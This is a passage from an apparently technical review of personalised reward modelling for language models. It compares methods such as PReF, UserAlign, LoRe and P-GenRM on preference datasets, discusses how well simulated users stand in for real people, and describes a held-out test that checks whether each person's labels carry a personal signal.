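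Collecting more labels from a new person often improves accuracy only slightly. On simulated users built from HelpSteer2, raising the number of labels from 10 to 50 increased PerSPL's accuracy only from 65.5% to 66.0%. A few weights can be fitted with few labels, and once they are fitted, the quality of the directions limits the predictions.

The language model's ability to judge answers also limits accuracy. CoPL's graph predicted 85% to 90% of unseen choices when the answers were already in the graph. The reward model built from it, which has to judge new text, predicted only 62% to 64%. A model trained separately for each type of simulated user, with every label available, was about as accurate. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, two older personalised methods scored 58% and 62% on Chatbot Arena, far below the pooled model. But these methods ran on much smaller language models, so their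 low scores may not be due to how they share information between people.

### Choosing the next question

Labels tell us more when the system chooses each comparison in light of the person's earlier answers. If Ana has already compared eight pairs that differ in length, a ninth will add little, while a pair that differs in formality could add a lot. PReF measures this with

uncertainty = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d)

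where d lists how far the two answers differ on each direction, and H is a table of how much the earlier comparisons revealed. Each earlier comparison adds its squared difference on a direction, multiplied by p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of the person's choice. A comparison whose result was almost certain adds almost nothing.

Suppose H starts at 1 for both length and formality. Eight pairs that differ by 1 in length, each with a predicted chance near 50%, add 8 × 0.25 = 2 to the entry for length, making it 3. Another such pair has an uncertainty of 1/√3 = 0.58, compared with 1 for a pair that differs by 1 in formality, so PReF would next use a pair that differs in formality. It generates two answers at opposite ends of whichever mix of directions is most uncertain, rather than searching for a suitable pair.

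With this method, 15 questions gave the same accuracy as more than 40 randomly chosen ones. Language models answered the questions, so the reduction might differ with real people.

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, tested adaptive questions on 960 real participants. Their method, UserAlign, tries to find the best answer for a person to one prompt from a pool of 20 texts or 40 images. It uses ready-made embeddings and no labels from other people. Each question shows the answer that currently looks best beside the one that could beat it by the most, given the preference weights still plausible for that person. After each choice, UserAlign discards all weights inconsistent with that choice. It can stop once no other answer could beat the current best by more than a set margin.

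A model that treats every choice as free of error needs fewer questions, but one wrong answer can lead it to rule out the person's true preferences. Someone who clicks the wrong answer 5% of the time has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten questions.

In the experiment, half the participants role-played a person from a short description and half followed their own tastes. They answered 10 questions about food recommendations or 20 about images, then compared the chosen answer with the model's default without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they preferred the chosen answer after adaptive questions and after the same number of random ones.

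| Task | Whose tastes | Adaptive questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 10 questions | Role-played | 89.2% | 78.3% |
| Food, 10 questions | Own | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images, 20 questions | Role-played | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| Images, 20 questions | Own | 82.4% | 79.2% |

An answer picked at random from the pool won only 42% to 47% of the time, so even random questions helped a lot. Each figure comes from 120 sessions, so the 3-point advantage for people's own tastes in images could easily be chance. The 9-point advantage for food is more convincing but still uncertain.

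UserAlign starts afresh with every prompt, and few users would answer ten questions before each reply. PReF's weights carry over to later prompts, so it is better suited to collecting individual-level data. Adaptive questions still have two drawbacks for this purpose. People see different comparisons, so they have fewer items in common, and the questions never cover a preference that the system's directions leave out. A collector can limit both problems by including some randomly chosen items that everyone sees and using them to test the result.

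### How well simulated users match individuals

Many of the simulated users in these studies have the structure that the methods assume. Barreto and colleagues' raters like or dislike each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, and choose the answer with the higher total. Each PersonalLLM user scores answers with a weighted sum of ten reward models, and each HelpSteer2 user with a weighted sum of five human ratings. Good results on these users show that a method can recover a few weights when preferences really are weighted sums, but not that real people's preferences take this form.

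Simulated choices are also unusually consistent. Real people often contradict themselves, but Barreto and colleagues' simulated raters never do. When the same researchers used existing reward models as users, they kept only the examples on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. This concentrated the test on divisive items, where personalisation can help most.

Other studies have a language model play the user. Shenfeld and colleagues added labels to PRISM this way, following a procedure from an earlier project, PERSONA, whose simulated judgements they describe as highly correlated with human preferences. High overall agreement doesn't mean that a simulation captures individuals' preferences. In Dong and colleagues' study, the majority's label alone matched most of the choices made by the busiest Reddit annotators, so a simulator that gave everyone the majority's opinion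 would look accurate for these people without containing any information about them as individuals. Bose and colleagues warn that language models used as judges tend to favour dominant preferences and undervalue minority ones.

Two results suggest that individuals are hard to imitate. Barreto and colleagues showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten of a rater's choices and asked them to predict another. Both models did no better than chance, although the raters were artificial and had odd tastes. In both tasks of Pădurean and colleagues' experiment, adaptive questions worked better for people playing a role than for people following their own tastes. A one-sentence description is probably simpler and more consistent than a real person, and simulated users are often little more than such a description.

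Simulated users can still help with the first stage. PReF learned its directions entirely from them, and 28 real volunteers preferred the resulting answers. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the directions from their highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and the descriptions included contrasts that real people also care about, such as informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate. A collector short of money could therefore learn provisional directions from simulated users and spend the budget on real people's labels for fitting and testing the weights.

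Before relying on simulated users for anything more, a collector can check them against real ones. The collector gives the simulator 30 of Ana's 50 labels and has it predict the other 20. If its predictions are no more accurate than using the majority's label, or are just as accurate when it is given Ben's 30 labels instead of Ana's, it isn't simulating Ana.

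## Testing whether the labels predict the person

A reward model fitted to Ana's labels will usually predict her later choices better than chance, but so will a model fitted to everyone's pooled labels, because she shares many preferences with other people. Her labels contain personal signal only if they help predict her later choices better than the pooled model does. They should also predict her choices better than somebody else's labels would.

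### Comparing a person's own model with other people's

The test has four steps:

1. Set aside some of each person's conversation turns, along with every label from those turns.
2. Fit a population model to everyone's remaining labels, and a personal model that also takes account of who gave them.
3. Predict each person's held-out choices with the population's model, with the person's own, and with that of another person picked at random.
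4. Average the differences in accuracy over people.

The tester should hold out whole turns rather than individual pairs, because one choice can produce several pairs. If Ana picks the best of four answers, her choice gives three pairs with the same winner, and a model trained on two of them could predict the third just by recognising that answer. For the same reason, if several people labelled an item, they should hold it out for all of those people.

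The two comparisons together show where a gain comes from:

| Own model against another person's | Own model against the population's | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The labels contain personal signal, and the model can use it |
| Better | No better | The labels contain some personal signal, but too little to outweigh the noise |
| No better | Better | The population's model is poor, and almost any further fitting helps |
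| No better | No better | The model has found no personal signal |

A few held-out choices can't precisely measure how well a model predicts one person. If a model correctly predicts 65% of Ana's choices, its score on 20 of them has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The average over many people is far more precise. The budget suggested earlier for fitting individuals pays for 322 people with 20 test labels each, or 6,440 choices. If the personal and population models disagree on a fifth of these, the test can measure the difference in their accuracy to within about 1.1 points at 95% confidence, assuming the choices are independent.

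People's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. Dong and colleagues call the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and this limit the room for personalisation. In the small study where people repeated 68% of their choices after three days, even a perfect model could predict at most about 80% of their choices. If a pooled model already predicts 65%, personalisation can add at most about 15 percentage points.

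### No gain on Community Alignment or PRISM

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues ran this test on the two largest public datasets described earlier that keep each person's labels separate. Their model uses shared directions and personal weights, but splits the weights into a part that everyone shares and a deviation for each person. Unlike LoRe's weights, these weights can be negative. Setting all the deviations to zero leaves a population model, so the change in accuracy shows how much the deviations contribute.

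The researchers selected 200 people from Community Alignment who had English-language conversations and at least 50 usable pairs each. The median person had 225 pairs, or about 75 best-of-four choices. The researchers held out 20% of turns to tune the model and another 20% to test it.

The pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings predicted 64.0% of the test pairs correctly when used alone. Fitting the new model raised this by 3.0 points, but all the gain came from the part shared across people. The personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across training runs and settings. A person's own direction predicted their choices about as well as that of another person chosen at random.

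Entirely removing the penalty on large deviations, which might have suppressed real differences, still left a change of −0.12 ± 0.24 points. The personal part also didn't help the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250.

The researchers also fitted the shared part to 140 people and adapted the model to the other 60, using a few pairs from each:

| Pairs from each new person | Population's direction | After adapting | Change in points |
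|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The loss from five pairs is smaller than its standard deviation over three runs, so it could easily be chance. But adaptation didn't help at any of the four sizes. These sizes also overstate the amount of data, since 50 pairs can come from as few as 17 best-of-four choices.

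In PRISM, too, a person's own direction predicted their held-out pairs no better than another person's did, in a test of 1,029 people and 15,754 pairs. The labels did contain useful information about the population. In a separate fit, the shared direction predicted 63.3% of PRISM's held-out pairs, compared with 59.0% for the pretrained reward model.

Shared preferences learned from one group of people also applied to another. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The first half's direction predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, almost as many as the second half's own direction did (67.2%).

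### Checking that the test can find a personal signal

A null result is informative only if the test would have detected a signal of reasonable size. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their test would do so, using two datasets in which they had planted the answer.

The first dataset contained 60 simulated users, each with qualities they liked and disliked. Each user judged about 240 pairs of answers, close to the median in the Community Alignment test, and the answers came from a shared pool of 1,200. Users disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. On one split of the data, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while a user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction predicted their choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's direction did.

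For the second check, the researchers used PRISM's real embeddings but replaced people's existing preferences along one direction with an artificial one, which was positive for one group and negative for another. With 15 pairs per person, the model's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Personal directions reached 88%, while a single direction for everyone stayed at 57%. PRISM's few labels per person are therefore enough to recover a preference of this kind.

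The injected preference was strong, at half the median distance between the embeddings of two answers, and the only other strength reported was eight times greater. Neither check shows how weak a preference can be before the model fails to detect it.

Both checks also use linear preferences, which can be expressed as a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. Real people's preferences may not be linear.

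### Why LoRe's accuracy fell from 98% to 59%

Eldagla and colleagues also re-evaluated LoRe, using the code that its developers had released. They found two faults.

The more serious problem was in the formatting. The code stored the preferred answer as ordinary text but the rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answer reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation alone, and the held-out data contained the same clue. When the researchers formatted both answers the same way, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model's.

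The second fault affected that baseline. The code loaded part of an unrelated internal layer instead of the pretrained model's scoring layer, so the comparison wasn't with the real reward model.

The original LoRe paper, by Bose and colleagues in April 2025, claims that the method generalises better to new users than earlier ones. Eldagla and colleagues say that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the preprocessing fault affected the accuracies in that paper.

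The faults were in the code around the method, not in the idea of shared directions. Xu and colleagues' results for LoRe on real people, described in the previous section, range from 65% to 78%, so the formatting clue probably didn't affect them. On the corrected Community Alignment data, though, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the pretrained reward model. It fitted 99.5% of its training pairs but predicted only about 61% of the test pairs, a sign that it had mostly memorised the training data.

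Testing each person's model on another person's choices would have exposed the formatting fault immediately. Everyone's rejected answers had the same brackets, so Ben's model would also have predicted about 98% of Ana's choices.

### What the null result leaves open

Community Alignment's survey found wide variation in the values people preferred, so the result doesn't show that people want the same answers. It is still unclear why a model with 225 pairs per person couldn't use any such differences.

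Personal preferences may be too weak or too rare to affect the average. If they raised accuracy by 10 points for one person in 20 and made no difference for the rest, the average gain would be only half a point. Looking at people separately wouldn't settle the matter either, because only about 45 of each person's 225 pairs are in the test set, which gives a standard error of about 7 points.

Preferences may also depend on the prompt. Suppose Ana wants short answers to factual questions and long ones about personal problems. If she asks equal numbers of each, a model with a single weight on length would give it a value near zero, as if she were indifferent. Across 66,540 held-out pairs, the answer with more words won only 50.8% of the time. People therefore have almost no shared preference for length, but their preferences could still differ from person to person or change with the subject.

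Both tests used embeddings from one frozen reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and those embeddings may have lost differences that matter to individuals. Repeating the tests with embeddings from several models, or training the embeddings and the personal weights together, would check this directly.

People may also have had too little to disagree about, especially in PRISM, where most comparisons are between two answers from the same model. Community Alignment's answers are more varied, but its shared prompts leave out many divisive subjects, and restricting the test to English removed many of the people whose preferences might have differed most.

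### Evidence that personalisation works

The best evidence that real people's labels contain information about their individual preferences comes from *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its model reads some of a person's earlier choices, describes what that person seems to want, and writes a list of weighted criteria for scoring the answers. The criteria can change with the prompt, so the model could learn that Ana wants short answers only to factual questions.

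The researchers tested it on versions of Chatbot Arena and PRISM that an earlier project filtered to keep difficult examples from highly personalisable users. The table gives results for 8-billion-parameter models. GPO, VPL and PAL are older personalised methods, and "similar people" are those whose inferred preferences most resemble the user's.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
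| GPO | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| P-GenRM, one set of scores | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, eight sets from the person's own history | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| P-GenRM, eight sets from similar people's histories | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 sets from the person and 8 from similar people | 75.9% | 68.1% |

With one set of scores, P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. Some of this gain could come from the difference in method, because P-GenRM reasons in words before it scores an answer and the pooled model doesn't. A person's history also gives the model examples of what people in general like, so it could improve predictions even if the model learned nothing specific to that person.

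Replacing the person's own history with those of similar people, which comes closer to the own-against-other test, lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 8.1 on PRISM. These drops are hard to explain if everyone's history carries the same information.

This test isn't quite conclusive, because the history consists of earlier turns and may include some from the conversation being tested. Ana's reaction to an answer about grief two minutes earlier could help predict her next choice without revealing a lasting preference. A cleaner test would take the history from other conversations and check whether it predicts the person's choices better than a randomly chosen person's history does. The gains also may not apply to typical users because of the filtering.

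This result and the null result can both be right, because a linear model on frozen embeddings may miss preferences that a language model can detect from the prompts, the answers and the person's past choices. A collector who sees no gain from simple personal weights should try a language model before deciding that the labels contain no personal signal.

#### Large gains with simulated users

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. On the two datasets of simulated users, accuracy differed by as much as 36% between methods when users strongly disagreed, and the best personalised method beat separate models for each user by up to 6%. On the third, which contains the Reddit summary labels of five real annotators, nearly all the methods performed alike, including the one without personalisation. Those annotators mostly agreed with the majority, so there was little room for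 improvement.

A method that works well on simulated users can do poorly on real people. With 30 to 300 labels from each new simulated user, GPO came close to models trained on that user's full set of labels. In Zhang and colleagues' test on real people, GPO scored 6 to 9 points below the pooled model. The two studies used different language models and amounts of data, so the comparison is only rough.

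The gains from reward features were also measured in simulations. Barreto and colleagues tested their method on 500 new simulated raters and varied how likely each rater was to like a given feature. As the raters' preferences became more varied, the pooled model became less accurate, while a model with at least 32 learned features lost almost no accuracy.

When Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models to simulate users, their method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases, with 50 labels from each new user. They expected a larger advantage with real people, because each reward model already averages over many individuals. Eldagla and colleagues' results on PRISM and Community Alignment don't support that expectation, but they used a frozen embedding, whereas Barreto and colleagues trained the whole model.

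*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed. It cites *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which found that plain baselines often match or beat personalised methods, both at predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting answers.

### When differences between people make personalisation learnable

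Kang tried to explain these conflicting results by working out when a system can learn shared directions and personal weights efficiently. In his main model, the system serves a fixed set of users over many rounds. Each round, it offers one user some answers, observes the choice and updates its estimates. Its regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the gap between the user's score for their best answer and their score for the answer the system currently ranks highest.

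The result depends on how varied the users' weights are. Suppose every user has Ana's weights, 1 on warmth and 2 on religious content. Their choices reveal only the total, warmth + 2 × religious content. If the system overstates an answer's warmth by 2 points and understates its religious content by 1, Ana's score doesn't change (2 − 2 = 0), so the mistake can't be detected from her labels. Ben's weights are 1 and −2, so the same mistake raises his score by 4 points (2 + 2), and his choices will reveal it.

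Kang's user-diversity condition requires users' weights to cover every direction in which such a mistake could change somebody's best answer. A simple way to guarantee this is for the matrix

G = average over users of w wᵀ

to have full rank, where w is a user's list of weights. This means that no combination of directions is invisible to everyone. With two directions, we can check that the determinant isn't zero:

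- If every user is like Ana, G has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and its determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0.
- If half are like Ana and half like Ben, G has rows (1, 0) and (0, 4), and its determinant is 4.

Kang proves that when the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. The system can achieve this simply by always favouring the answers that its current estimates rank highest. He also proves that when the condition fails, regret under any method in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

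The proofs assume that each user's best answer beats the next best by at least a fixed margin. This excludes near-ties, which are common when answers are alike. The assumption also raises a question about the second proof. If two models give every user nearly the same scores, they must recommend the same answers because of the margin, so it is unclear how diversity could fail while the other assumptions hold. The argument that diversity helps is more convincing than the claim that it is necessary.

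Kang proves a similar result for previously collected labels. Each tenfold reduction in the permitted regret requires only a fixed number of extra labels. He presents diversity as the key to this result too, but the theorem as stated doesn't assume it.

A fixed limit on regret can still be very high. Kang tested the theory on ten simulated users over 400,000 rounds, an average of 40,000 choices each. Regret came mostly from the early rounds, as predicted, but the experiment provides little evidence about what a system can learn from 50 labels per person. The main theorems also cover only a fixed set of users, not new ones. The simulation's diversity measure uses the true weights, which a collector would have to estimate first.

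The theory is still useful for deciding whom to recruit. A thousand people like Ana would give a precise estimate of what Ana wants, but would do little to help the model distinguish warmth from religious content. Adding a few people like Ben would help more than another thousand like Ana. But a few labels may not reveal how people differ, so the held-out test is still necessary.

### Testing newly written answers

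Researchers can use held-out labels to test predictions about answers that people have already judged. But a personalised system will write new answers, and Bose and colleagues point out that researchers working with an existing dataset can't ask its users about them. Many researchers therefore use a reward model or another language model as the judge.

Reward models and language-model judges are poor substitutes for the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained reward models' scores correlated at only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. The stronger language-model judges did about as well. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and the paper argues that the user should ideally be the judge.

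A collector who can invite annotators back can run the own-against-other test on new answers. For each prompt, the annotator compares an answer fitted to their own labels with one fitted to a randomly chosen other person's, without knowing which is which. If people really choose their own version 55% of the time, about 780 choices give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%. That is 39 people making 20 choices each, or somewhat more because one person's choices aren't fully independent.
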